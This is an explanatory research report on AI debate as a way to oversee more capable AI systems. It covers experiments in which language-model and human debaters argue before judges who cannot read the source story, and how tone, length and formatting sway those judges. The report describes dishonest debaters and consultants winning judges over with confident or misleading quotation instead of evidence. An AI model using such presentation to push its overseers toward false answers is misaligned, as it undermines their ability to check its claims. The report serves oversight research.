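# How a judge's expertise, access to the source and time change the effect of presentation in debate

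## Debates about a text the judge may not read

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two copies of the system argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once they cannot, training may only teach the model to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

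Debate adds an opponent who points out flaws in an answer, so the judge only has to recognise them rather than find them. Irving and his co-authors based the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a debater who says something false is easy to beat, and a system trained to win debates learns to be honest. They also said that the claim is empirical, and whether it holds depends largely on the judge. A judge who tends to side with the longer or more confident speech rewards length and confidence, even when the facts favour the other side.

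In 2018 AI systems were still weaker than people at most tasks, so it was hard to test debate on a system more capable than its judge. Irving and colleagues suggested simulating this gap by letting the debaters see something the judge cannot and limiting how much of it they can pass on. The debaters then know more than the judge, even if they do not think any better. In a small trial, the debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of its pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the pictures. Later experiments used a story instead of a picture.

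### One question, two protocols

In an invented example, the text is a science-fiction story of about twenty pages. A woman named Ilse Marrow tends a signal beacon on a small moon. On the last night, the beacon goes dark and a supply ship flies past. The question is why the beacon went dark. Answer A, which is correct, is that Marrow wanted the ship to miss the moon. Answer B is that the beacon's power cell failed. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge has only the question and the two answers.

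In a *debate*, each debater argues for a different answer. The debater for B quotes an early line from the story about the cell running low since spring. The debater for A replies with a line from the last page, in which Marrow looks at a new cell and shuts the drawer on it. Software checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified if it matches word for word. This confirms that the words occur in the story but not what comes before or after them, so B's quotation can be both genuine and misleading.

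The details vary between studies. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, the two debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns, with at most 750 characters a turn, of which 250 may be quotation. After each round the judge can put questions, states a probability for each answer, and chooses whether to go on. The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

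where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with a probability of one half scores −1. One who goes on twice and ends at 90% for the correct answer scores about −0.25, and one who ends at 90% for the wrong answer after the same two rounds scores about −3.4. Bluffing therefore costs a good deal and patience costs a little. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length instead: three rounds and at most 900 words, which the judge reads before choosing. (They also ran an interactive form, in which the judge could comment between rounds.)

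In *consultancy*, the protocol with which debate is compared, the judge talks to a single adviser, whom the experimenters assign to one answer, the correct one half the time. An adviser assigned B will quote the line about the failing cell and not mention the drawer. The judge may ask whether Marrow had a spare, and the adviser may dodge the question. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's allowance of words and quotations so that the judge could receive as much material per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, where one person faces one expert of unknown honesty. Any difference in the judge's accuracy between debate and consultancy is an estimate of how much having an opponent helps.

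### Where the questions come from

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY*, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long texts. It holds 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The question writers, many of whom had a literature degree or had taught the subject, read each text in full and earned a bonus for questions that were clear but hard to answer by skimming.

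To identify those questions, Pang and colleagues gave each one to five annotators under a time limit. Each annotator read the question and its four options at their own pace, then saw the text for 40 seconds and had 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared. Questions that most of the five got wrong went into the HARD subset, which makes up half of the dataset. Other annotators answered the same questions with no time limit, and the researchers discarded any question on which these annotators reached no majority or which most of them thought ambiguous.

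In a separate estimate of human accuracy, three new annotators read each of 20 texts with no time limit. Their majority vote matched the accepted answer on 93.5% of all questions and on 89.1% of the HARD ones. The hurried annotators had averaged 48.2% over all questions, where guessing would give 25%. Questions were classed as HARD only if the hurried annotators failed on them, so their failure on that subset is not a separate finding. The effect of the time limit also varied, as their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attributed to better ways of searching the text.

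Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both kept only HARD questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues therefore treat 89% as a lower bound on what a careful reader of the story would score. Both teams also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Both teams also used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. If the questions had been about history or medicine, some judges would have known the answers, and nobody could have told whether the debate had helped them. Nobody knows anything about Ilse Marrow beforehand, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But when Khan and colleagues showed people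 only the question and the two answers, they picked the right one 60% of the time, so the answers themselves seem to contain clues. Model judges may also have seen these old stories in training, though one that was given neither the text nor any arguments scored 48%, about the same as guessing.

Using fiction also makes the judge unusually dependent on what the debaters present. A judge can check a claim about the real world against other things they know, but for a claim about an invented moon they have little besides the arguments and quotations. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could simply make up a different story. These experiments are therefore useful for studying dependence, but they could make presentation look more powerful than it would be elsewhere.

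### What counts as presentation

A *presentation cue* is a feature of how someone expresses an argument that can change while the content stays the same. Cues include a confident tone, technical vocabulary, fluent prose, headings or bullet points, and extra length that adds no fact or reason. The *presentation effect* is the change in the judge's choice when only the cue changes. In the example, an experimenter might rewrite the speech for answer B in a more confident tone, keeping the same quotation and reasoning, and count how many more judges choose B.

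In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about who committed the crime in short detective stories that the judges had not read. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by making them wordier, filling them with professional-sounding jargon, adding logical fallacies, or using anchoring, the pull of whatever a judge hears first. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. Across 369 people, each judging one debate, the rewriting moved choices towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges had been evenly divided to begin with, a shift of that size would give a split of about 59 to 41.

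The 8.6-point figure reflects more than presentation. The wordier speeches also added a supporting reason, and the anchoring speeches changed where earlier information came up again, so both changed the plan of the argument as well as its style. A fallacy, too, is arguably a flaw in reasoning rather than style. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other, so the 8.6 points come from rewrites that had already swayed a model. None of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect on its own.

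Liu and colleagues rewrote the speeches for the true culprit as often as those for the innocent suspect. Judges could choose the side with the rewritten speeches every time and still, on average, be right as often as before, because half the time that side would be correct. The effect of presentation is therefore separate from any loss of accuracy, and a study that reports only how often judges were right does not measure how easily style swayed them.

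### The text, the time and the knowledge

A *moderator* is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. This report considers three moderators of the presentation effect. *Source access* is whether the judge can read the text that the debaters are arguing about. A hidden-text judge sees only the arguments and any quotations in them, while an informed judge can also read the source. *Time* is how long the judge has with the available material. *Expertise* is training in the domain of the question. A domain expert has this training and a lay judge does not, regardless of whether either can read the source.

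A judge can lack any one of expertise, access to the source and time while having the other two. People easily confuse these three limits because each leaves a judge unable to check what a debater says.

The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues lacked only access to the text. The stories are in ordinary English and require no training to read, so the judges could have answered the questions by reading them if the rules had allowed it. They could also take their time over the arguments, though each further round brought a small deduction.

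The annotators in Pang and colleagues' timed task lacked only time. They had the whole text on the screen and could search it by keyword. They were also capable readers. Everyone in the pool had passed a reading comprehension test, and the researchers invited the same people to do both the timed and the untimed task.

Irving and colleagues offer a thought experiment about a judge who lacks only knowledge. Two debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never seen. One claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the other answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Even with the proof open at the right page and a free afternoon to read it, the judge would not know what most of the words mean, so the debaters have to continue until they narrow the dispute to a step simple enough for the judge to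 check.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked lay judges about scientific and technological developments that few people have heard of, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were copies of a strong language model, and their advantage over the judges was better knowledge of the subject rather than access to a hidden passage.

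Debaters can have an advantage over the judge because of an *information gap*, where they have read something the judge has not, or an *ability gap*, where they reason better or know more although nobody has withheld anything. People who fear they will one day have to supervise a superior system are thinking of the ability gap at least as much as the information gap, but the story experiments create only an information gap. Michael and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, and say it is unclear how their result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

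Style may decide these debates because information is hidden, or for another reason. Suppose that judges who cannot read the story about Ilse Marrow lean towards whichever debater sounds surer. The natural explanation is that they cannot check the claims, so how a debater speaks is one of the few things they can go on. If so, the effect should fade when they are given the story. But a judge who has the story and only 45 seconds cannot check much either, nor can a judge who has the proof but knows no mathematics, and nothing is hidden from either of them. A confident speech may also sway people who could check it but do not bother.

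## How to measure whether the judge's position changes the effect of style

Suppose that a confident speech for the wrong answer wins over fewer judges once they can read the story about Ilse Marrow. These judges may care as much as before about how a debater sounds, but the last page may give them such a good reason to pick answer A that a confident tone for B no longer changes their choice. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that reading the story made them care less about tone.

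Counting verdicts does not distinguish between these explanations, but they predict different results on questions where the story gives only a faint hint of the answer. On those questions, tone would sway readers who still care about it nearly as easily as people who had not read the story, but it would not sway readers who have stopped caring about it.

### Evidence and style on one scale

Working with log-odds instead of percentages helps to tell the two apart. If a judge picks the true answer with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Each further step of 1 adds fewer percentage points than the one before.

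In a simple model, the judge's log-odds for the true answer are a sum of two terms:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *c* + *s*

Here *c* is the content evidence, meaning whatever favours the true answer in the arguments, the quotations and (for an informed judge) the source. The style term *s* is positive when the true side has the more polished speech, negative by the same amount when the false side does, and zero when the speeches are equally polished.

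Let the size of *s* be 0.4. A hidden-text judge has learned only a little from the competing quotations, so *c* is 0.2. With the polish on the true side, the log-odds are 0.6 and the judge is right 65% of the time. With the polish on the false side, they are −0.2 and the judge is right 45% of the time. A judge who has read the story has much better evidence, say *c* = 2.0. Switching the polish from the true side to the false side then lowers the log-odds from 2.4 to 1.6.

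| Judge | Correct, polish on true side | Correct, polish on false side | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (*c* = 0.2) | 65% | 45% | 20 | 2.2 |
| Text read (*c* = 2.0) | 92% | 83% | 9 (8.5 before rounding) | 2.2 |

Both judges give style the same weight, but it makes one lose 20 percentage points and the other, the reader, about 9. For the reader to lose 20 points, *s* would have to be about 0.89, more than twice as large. A smaller effect in percentage points therefore does not show that informed judges give style less weight.

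Percentage points are still the right measure of how many verdicts a polished speaker can flip under given conditions. Explaining why that number fell, or predicting whether it will stay low on harder questions, requires knowing how much weight the judge gives to style.

### How large the style term might be

Researchers who rank chatbots already use this kind of model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. The site's ranking came from a regression that predicted each vote from which two chatbots were being compared. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and formatting. They divided the difference in length by the total length of both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of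 20 and 40. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) uses the same regression to estimate what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. These votes have no official right answer, so the difference in strength between the two chatbots takes the place of *c*.

The fitted coefficients give some idea of whether 0.4 is realistic. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare chatbots trained by AI agents. A one-standard-deviation gap in length added 0.17 to the log-odds in the first round of voting and 0.39 in the second, though the first-round uncertainty range included zero. For comparison, they give a 2024 value of 0.25 from Chatbot Arena. So 0.4 is on the high side for length alone, but formatting adds to it. A similar gap in the number of list items was worth another 0.29 in the first round and 0.22 in the second.

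The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests an effect of similar size. A shift of 8.6 percentage points from an even split is about 0.35 in log-odds. Their rewriting changed more than presentation, so the effect of style alone could be smaller.

### What a shrinking effect can mean

An answer's position on the screen is also a presentation cue, since its content is the same whether it appears as A or B. Khan and colleagues found that their human judges' accuracy depended only slightly on position after a debate or consultancy, and clearly more when the judges had seen only the question and the two answers.

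The arguments may have drawn people's attention away from position, but the same result could occur with no change in attention. People given no arguments were right about 60% of the time, and judges of debates about 88%. The same slight lean towards one position, measured in log-odds, changes accuracy more than twice as much at 60% as at 88%.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, made the comparison in log-odds, using 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government counterpart to Chatbot Arena. Users there can vote after one exchange with the two models or continue the conversation first. A one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in votes after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds in votes after several. In log-odds, the effect fell from 0.26 to 0.07, so the compression of win probabilities near 100% cannot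 explain the drop.

It is unclear why the effect of bold text was smaller, because users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits from the start. Not every cue showed the same drop. In a model that also included length and language, the advantage of a more varied vocabulary hardly changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

Even log-odds can mislead when a group mixes different kinds of judge. Suppose everyone has the story and gives style a weight of 0.4, but half find the decisive page (*c* = 4) and half miss it (*c* = 0). The group as a whole is right 79% of the time when the polish is on the true side and 69% when it is on the false side. The weight computed from these two figures is about 0.28 rather than 0.4. Giving people a long text to read could easily produce such a mixture, so the analysis has to allow for differences between judges and between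 questions before it compares weights.

### When it makes sense to rely on style

A judge can be right to give weight to style. If the polished side is right 60% of the time, a judge with no other information should give it a 60% chance of being right, which is about 0.4 in log-odds. In general, if the polished side is right with probability *r*, the best weight is ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), as long as the polish carries information that the judge has not already taken from the arguments. Outside debate experiments, *r* may well be above one half, because people who understand a subject often write about it more clearly.

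The arena votes leave this possibility open. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and some of those answers may have been longer because they were more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking with seven tests of what models can do. Removing the influence of formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. If formatting only misled voters, the correlation should have risen.

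Layout can also help a judge understand an argument. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved learning on average, though most of the studies were not about choosing between rival claims. In the model, this help changes *c*. A clear layout might hurt the false side by making the flaw in its argument easier to find.

A judge can't rely on style once the false side can copy it. Two copies of one language model can write equally well, so the debater assigned to argue that Marrow's power cell failed can easily sound as sure as its opponent, though it cannot produce a verified quotation that is not in the story. If both sides polish their speeches equally, the style terms cancel. If the false side works harder on its tone because it has less evidence, *r* drops below one half and the judge would do better to distrust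 polish.

In the worked example, style changes the hidden-text judge's accuracy only modestly. The judge would be right 55.0% of the time if style had no effect. With a style weight of 0.4, the judge is right 56.7% of the time if the true side is more polished in 60% of debates, and 52.8% of the time if it is more polished in 40%.

### Accuracy does not measure susceptibility

If each side has the polish half the time, the same judge is right 54.8% of the time. That is only 0.2 points below a judge who ignores style, even though moving the polish from one side to the other changes this judge's accuracy by 20 points. No debate experiment so far could detect a 0.2-point difference. A judge's *susceptibility*, the size of the effect that presentation has on them, can therefore be large while their average accuracy barely falls.

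Accuracy can also rise while susceptibility to style stays the same. When the judge in the example reads the story, average accuracy rises from 55% to 87%, but the weight on style stays at 0.4. So if informed judges are right more often than hidden-text judges, the source helped them, but they may be no better at resisting a confident speaker.

A very strong pull from style does lower an informed judge's accuracy. With *c* = 2.0 and a style weight of 2, average accuracy falls to 74%, compared with 88% for a reader who ignores style. But weaker evidence would lower accuracy too, and we can't tell from the average alone which one caused the drop.

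Reviewing only the judge's mistakes isn't enough to measure the effect of style. Michael and colleagues reviewed the sessions in which the judge chose wrongly and tagged the likely causes, one of which was that rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge. This helps show how debates go wrong, but it leaves out sessions in which style pushed the judge towards the right answer. The researchers also had no second version of each debate, with the same content in plainer language, to show what the judge would otherwise have chosen.

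### Four groups of judges

To find out whether access to the source changes the effect of presentation, researchers need to measure that effect both with judges who can read the source and with judges who cannot.

For the question about the beacon, the researchers would write each speech in a plain and a polished version, with the same reasons and quotations in both. Half the judges would get the polished speech for A against the plain one for B, and the other half the reverse. A coin toss would then decide whether each judge could also read the story. This makes four groups, or cells, in a *two-by-two design*:

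| | Polish on true side | Polish on false side |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the story | *H*₁ | *H*₂ |
| Can read the story | *I*₁ | *I*₂ |

Each entry stands for the share of correct verdicts in that cell. The presentation effect is *H*₁ − *H*₂ for the hidden-text judges and *I*₁ − *I*₂ for the informed ones. Moderation is the difference between these two differences:

(*H*₁ − *H*₂) − (*I*₁ − *I*₂)

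In the worked example, the difference is about 11 percentage points, but in log-odds it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Researchers should report both, because the first is about the verdicts and the second is about the weight judges give to style.

Random assignment prevents judges from choosing their own condition. On Compar:IA, people chose how long to talk to the models, so Zilinskas and colleagues call their comparison descriptive and propose an experiment that randomly varies formatting while keeping the content fixed. Li and colleagues also wanted randomised trials, because length and real quality may be correlated.

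Researchers can randomly assign a story or a time limit to a judge, but not a medical degree. Domain experts and lay judges therefore always differ in other ways, such as age or schooling, even when researchers randomly vary style within each group. Access to the source is also hard to test separately, because reading twenty pages takes time. If the informed judges must fit the story into the time that the others spend on the arguments alone, the experiment mixes the effect of access with the effect of time pressure.

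### How many judgments it takes

Estimating moderation takes a lot of data because moderation is a difference between two differences. With *n* independent judgments in each cell and accuracy near 50%, the variance of each cell's accuracy is 0.25/*n*. The estimate combines four cells, and their variances add up to 1/*n*, so its standard error is 1/√*n*.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to pass the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance). If *d* is the size of the moderation as a proportion, the number needed in each cell is

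*n* = (2.8/*d*)²

For a moderation of 10 percentage points, this gives about 784 judgments per cell, or 3,136 in all. For 20 points, it gives about 196 per cell, or 784 in all. Detecting a 10-point effect of style in hidden-text judges alone, who fill only two cells, would also take about 784 judgments in all. Testing whether reading the story changes the effect of style by 10 points therefore takes four times as much data.

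The result from Liu and colleagues suggests which effect sizes are plausible. If polish on one side gives a split of 59 to 41, moving it to the other side changes accuracy by about 17 points. If reading the source removed this effect entirely, about 265 judgments per cell would be enough to detect the change. If reading only halved the effect, detecting the change would take about 1,060 judgments per cell, or about 4,240 in all, compared with the 369 that Liu and colleagues had.

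Accuracy varies less in cells far from 50%, so a moderation measured in percentage points is easier to detect there. At the accuracies in the worked example, about 440 judgments per cell give an 80% chance of a significant result, even though the weight on style has not changed. Testing for a change in the weight itself, measured in log-odds, takes more judgments, about 1,360 per cell if reading the story cut *s* from 0.4 to 0.2. Most of the difficulty comes from the informed judges, who make so few mistakes that their accuracy provides little information about the effect of style. Using questions that careful readers still often get wrong would reduce the number of judgments needed.

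The best-known experiments with human judges are smaller than this and did not vary style, because they were designed to answer a different question. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in four cells of 76 to 154, crossing debate and consultancy with human and AI debaters. If the cells had crossed style with access instead, the sample could have reliably detected a change in the effect of style only if it was about 29 points or more. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments in their final test, also under four protocols. Spread evenly over a two-by-two design of style and access, these would have been enough to reliably detect a change of about 18 points.

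Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if every judgment were independent. The 953 judgments came from 21 people and covered 47 questions, about 45 per person and 20 per question. If the honest debater overlooks the best quotation on some question, most judges of that debate may reach the wrong verdict for the same reason. Twenty verdicts on one question therefore provide less information than one verdict on each of twenty questions.

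A standard correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgments per question in a cell and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgments of the same question. With *m* = 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the requirement from 784 judgments per cell to about 1,530.

Using the same questions in all four cells reduces the problem, because a question that is hard for everyone lowers all four accuracies and has little effect on the differences between them. But polish may matter a great deal on some questions and hardly at all on others, and only using more questions evens this out. Some judges may also be especially swayed by confident speakers, and evening that out takes more judges. A judge who has read a story can no longer judge it without that knowledge, so anyone who serves in both the hidden-text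 and informed cells needs a different story for each.

Michael and colleagues checked how much reusing judges affected their main comparison, between human debate and human consultancy. When they fitted a regression that allowed judges to differ in skill, the *p*-value rose from 0.04 to 0.0487, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This was for a simple difference between two conditions with 250 sessions in total.

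## Human judges who never see the text

Most of the evidence on how people judge debates about a text they can't see comes from two experiments, one from 2023 and one from 2024. In both, judges chose the right answer more than four times in five. Neither team measured the effect of presentation, but both reviewed the wrong verdicts to find their causes, and they rarely or never blamed style. This evidence is too thin to conclude that judges who can't see the text pay little attention to style.

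### Student debaters

The 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues all worked for New York University and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Most of the judges were practised debaters, who may be better than other people at telling a good argument from a good delivery. The judges could also learn from their mistakes, because they found out the right answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong.

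The debaters had good reason to use whatever persuaded the judge. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to their answer, whether or not it was true, and leaderboards ranked debaters by average score.

Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Judges who had only those excerpts and the debaters' arguments chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% in consultancy. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because debaters who had read the stories thought some of the official answers were disputable or wrong. The judges varied widely in skill. The best two judged 36 debates between them and were right in every one, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

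One of the published transcripts shows how informal these debates could be. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story called *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The debater for the right answer, that he wanted scapegoats, opened by complaining in slang that the story was confusing. After the first round the judge gave this answer only a 30% chance, believing that the debater's quotations did not mention arms. One of them did, and the judge later apologised for the mistake. By the end the judge gave the answer a 99% chance, because this debater's quotations came from later in the story and the opponent had not disputed them. The researchers chose this transcript because they found it interesting, so it may not be typical, but in this debate the order of events in the story mattered more than the informal opening.

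In another 87 debates, GPT-4 argued both sides. Judges were right 78% of the time, which is not significantly different from their accuracy with human debaters. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to style. The prompt told GPT-4 to use a casual tone and not to waste words trying to "sound" smart, but GPT-4 also offered much less evidence than the students. The two sides together could quote up to 500 characters a round, of which GPT-4 used 127 on average and the students used 362. About a third of what GPT-4 quoted had appeared earlier in the debate.

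### GPT-4-Turbo on both sides

Khan and colleagues used only language models as debaters. In their final test, both sides were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen versions of its argument, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the version it found most persuasive. This selection favored anything that might persuade a reader without the text, whether a good quotation or good phrasing.

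The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers through a company that supplies annotators. For a week the recruits practised on easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. The next week they judged hard questions about the stories without learning the answers. The researchers then dropped the quarter who agreed least with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations were poor. The 21 who remained made 2,362 judgments, about 110 each, in five weeks of trial runs before the final test. Unlike the students in New York, they never found out during these runs which of their verdicts were wrong.

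In the final test, judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, whether they read a finished transcript or could comment between rounds. They also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. On finished transcripts, they were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%. People scored 60% without any transcript, but on a separate batch of 24 questions, so a difference in difficulty may account for part of the 28-point gap.

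Both debaters worked from the same instructions, which asked for a "scholarly yet assertive tone" and about 100 words per argument. The researchers also filtered out arguments of fewer than 70 or more than 150 words. One model following one set of instructions will tend to sound much the same on both sides of a question, so the style term *s* was probably small in most of these debates. The 88% measures how well people judge under those conditions. Judges could have reached it whether they hardly notice style or would follow a more confident speaker if there were one.

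The researchers also tested weaker debaters with human judges, in a trial with 519 judgments. The judges were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 debated than when any of the GPT-4 debaters did. The two weaker models did about equally well with human judges, although the gap between them in a ranking based on model judges was larger than the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that different things persuade people and models. If so, a style that persuades a model judge may have no effect on a human one.

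### Why judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues tagged each wrong verdict in the sessions with human debaters with one or more causes. Khan and colleagues did the same for the 161 wrong verdicts in their final test, after reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. The table gives the main causes each team found in debates, except those related to when the judge stopped.

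| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Student debaters (2023) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Judge went by superficial behaviour | 13% | no such tag |
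| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | no such tag |

The percentages from the student debates are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, which would mean two cases of rhetoric and style and three of superficial behaviour. A debate could have several tags, so between three and five debates had at least one of these two. In consultancy, each tag appeared in 8% of about 25 wrong verdicts, or two cases each. The samples are small, so even if the coders tagged every debate correctly, two cases out of 24 are compatible with a true share anywhere between 1% and 27%.

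The full name of the tag for superficial behaviour is "Overweights honest debater style", which suggests that these judges had formed an idea of how an honest debater behaves and trusted whoever fitted it. That can be a sensible strategy, because lying leaves traces. The researchers had noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they hid the timing by holding back each pair of speeches until both were ready, though judges could still respond to how the speeches sounded.

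The figures in the study by Khan and colleagues are consistent with 57 wrong debate verdicts. In 38 of these, the correct side used its evidence poorly, often by overlooking a quotation that would have proved its answer or disproved a claim by the other side. The researchers had no tag for style, so their table does not show whether they looked for its influence and found none. The closest tag is for judges who sided with a dishonest consultant although there was no plausible evidence for the answer, which applies to 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, or about 15 cases. Something other than evidence must have persuaded those judges, possibly including the consultant's tone.

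The coding method also makes it easier to attribute a wrong verdict to evidence than to style. The coders knew that each verdict was wrong, and Khan and colleagues had access to the story. Someone who knows the answer and can search the text is likely to find a better quotation than the one the debater used, but has no comparable way to show that a confident tone changed the verdict.

Poor evidence and style can also both contribute to the same verdict. A debater who misses the best quotation leaves the judge with weak evidence, and a more polished opponent can change the most verdicts when evidence is weak, as in the worked example about the beacon. Some of the 38 verdicts that Khan and colleagues attributed to evidence could have gone the other way if the false side had sounded less sure.

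When Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Few questions can have had a wrong answer that lent itself to a more convincing speech, because most judges would have chosen that answer and pooling would not have helped. But each judge read a separately generated debate, so pooling also evened out differences between transcripts. Style could still have misled individual judges if the false side happened to sound better in some transcripts and worse in others. Pooling would have removed that effect too, and the gain in accuracy would have looked the same.

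### Short and long arguments

Khan and colleagues did vary one feature of presentation with human judges. To test whether length mattered, they had the models write either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument in their fifth trial run. The earlier runs had no word limits. The judges gave 578 verdicts on 32 questions.

Roughly tripling the length seems to have made little difference to how often judges were right after a debate. Accuracy on finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, which also differed in prompts and in how strongly the researchers had selected for persuasiveness. But the length trial was too small to reliably detect a small difference. It included consultancies as well as debates, and if the verdicts were split evenly across both protocols and both lengths, each combination had about 145. With that many verdicts, the trial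 could reliably detect a difference between short and long debates only if it was at least about 11 points, and even that assumes every verdict was independent of the others.

More importantly, both debaters in a debate had the same word limit, so the trial tested whether long debates are harder to judge than short ones. A judge who always sided with the longer speech would have done no worse in one condition than in the other, because neither condition allowed one debater more words than the other. To measure how much length sways judges, the researchers would have had to set a long speech against a short one. They did something close to this with a model as judge, and debaters with higher word targets won more often, but they report no such test with human judges.

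Longer arguments can also include more quotations and reasons, so even a debate between speeches of unequal length would not isolate length as a presentation cue unless the extra words added no content.

### What judges said they relied on

Khan and colleagues also sent the judges a questionnaire after the fourth trial run, and 16 of the 21 completed it. Thirteen (81%) said they mostly relied on quotations when making their decision. Nine found longer arguments easier to judge, while six saw no difference. None said they usually made up their mind after the first round. The judges answered before the length trial and the final test, so they were describing earlier debates, not the ones behind the 88% figure.

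The screen showed verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow, so quotations plausibly mattered a great deal to the judges. But a judge who relies on quotations still depends on the debater to explain what they mean. In the beacon example, the line about the cell running low since spring supports answer B only if the judge accepts that the cell was still in use on the last night. A judge might accept this because the debater sounds sure of it, and then truthfully report that the quotation decided the matter.

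People may also fail to notice what sways them. The judges who saw only a question and two answers tended to pick the answer in one position on the screen, and probably few of them would have given that as their reason. How Khan and colleagues chose their judges could have made such influences harder to see. They kept people who wrote good explanations, and a good writer can usually find a respectable reason for a verdict. They also kept people who tended to agree with the others. If a confident tone had swayed most of the group, this rule would have worked against those who resisted it. But ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so the rule can't have removed many good judges.

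Michael and colleagues collected ratings that could have provided a better test. After every session, the judge rated each debater's clarity from 1 to 5. If judges were more likely to choose the clearer debater even when that debater was defending the wrong answer, this would suggest that clarity had influenced them. But the judges gave these ratings after learning the right answer, and a judge who has just found out that a debater was defending a falsehood may well remember the speech as less clear than it seemed at the time.

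The notes from the group's feedback sessions contain a more direct hint. Their strategies for judging consultancies include a warning not to believe a debater just because they engage with the judge. A debater can respond to every question in a friendly way whichever answer they are defending. The warning was probably included because some participants had felt inclined to trust an attentive debater. The notes do not record how often this led to a wrong verdict.

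### Hidden-text experiments since 2024

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called experiments with people a key need for research on debate. Most of the human evidence since then concerns other kinds of debate.

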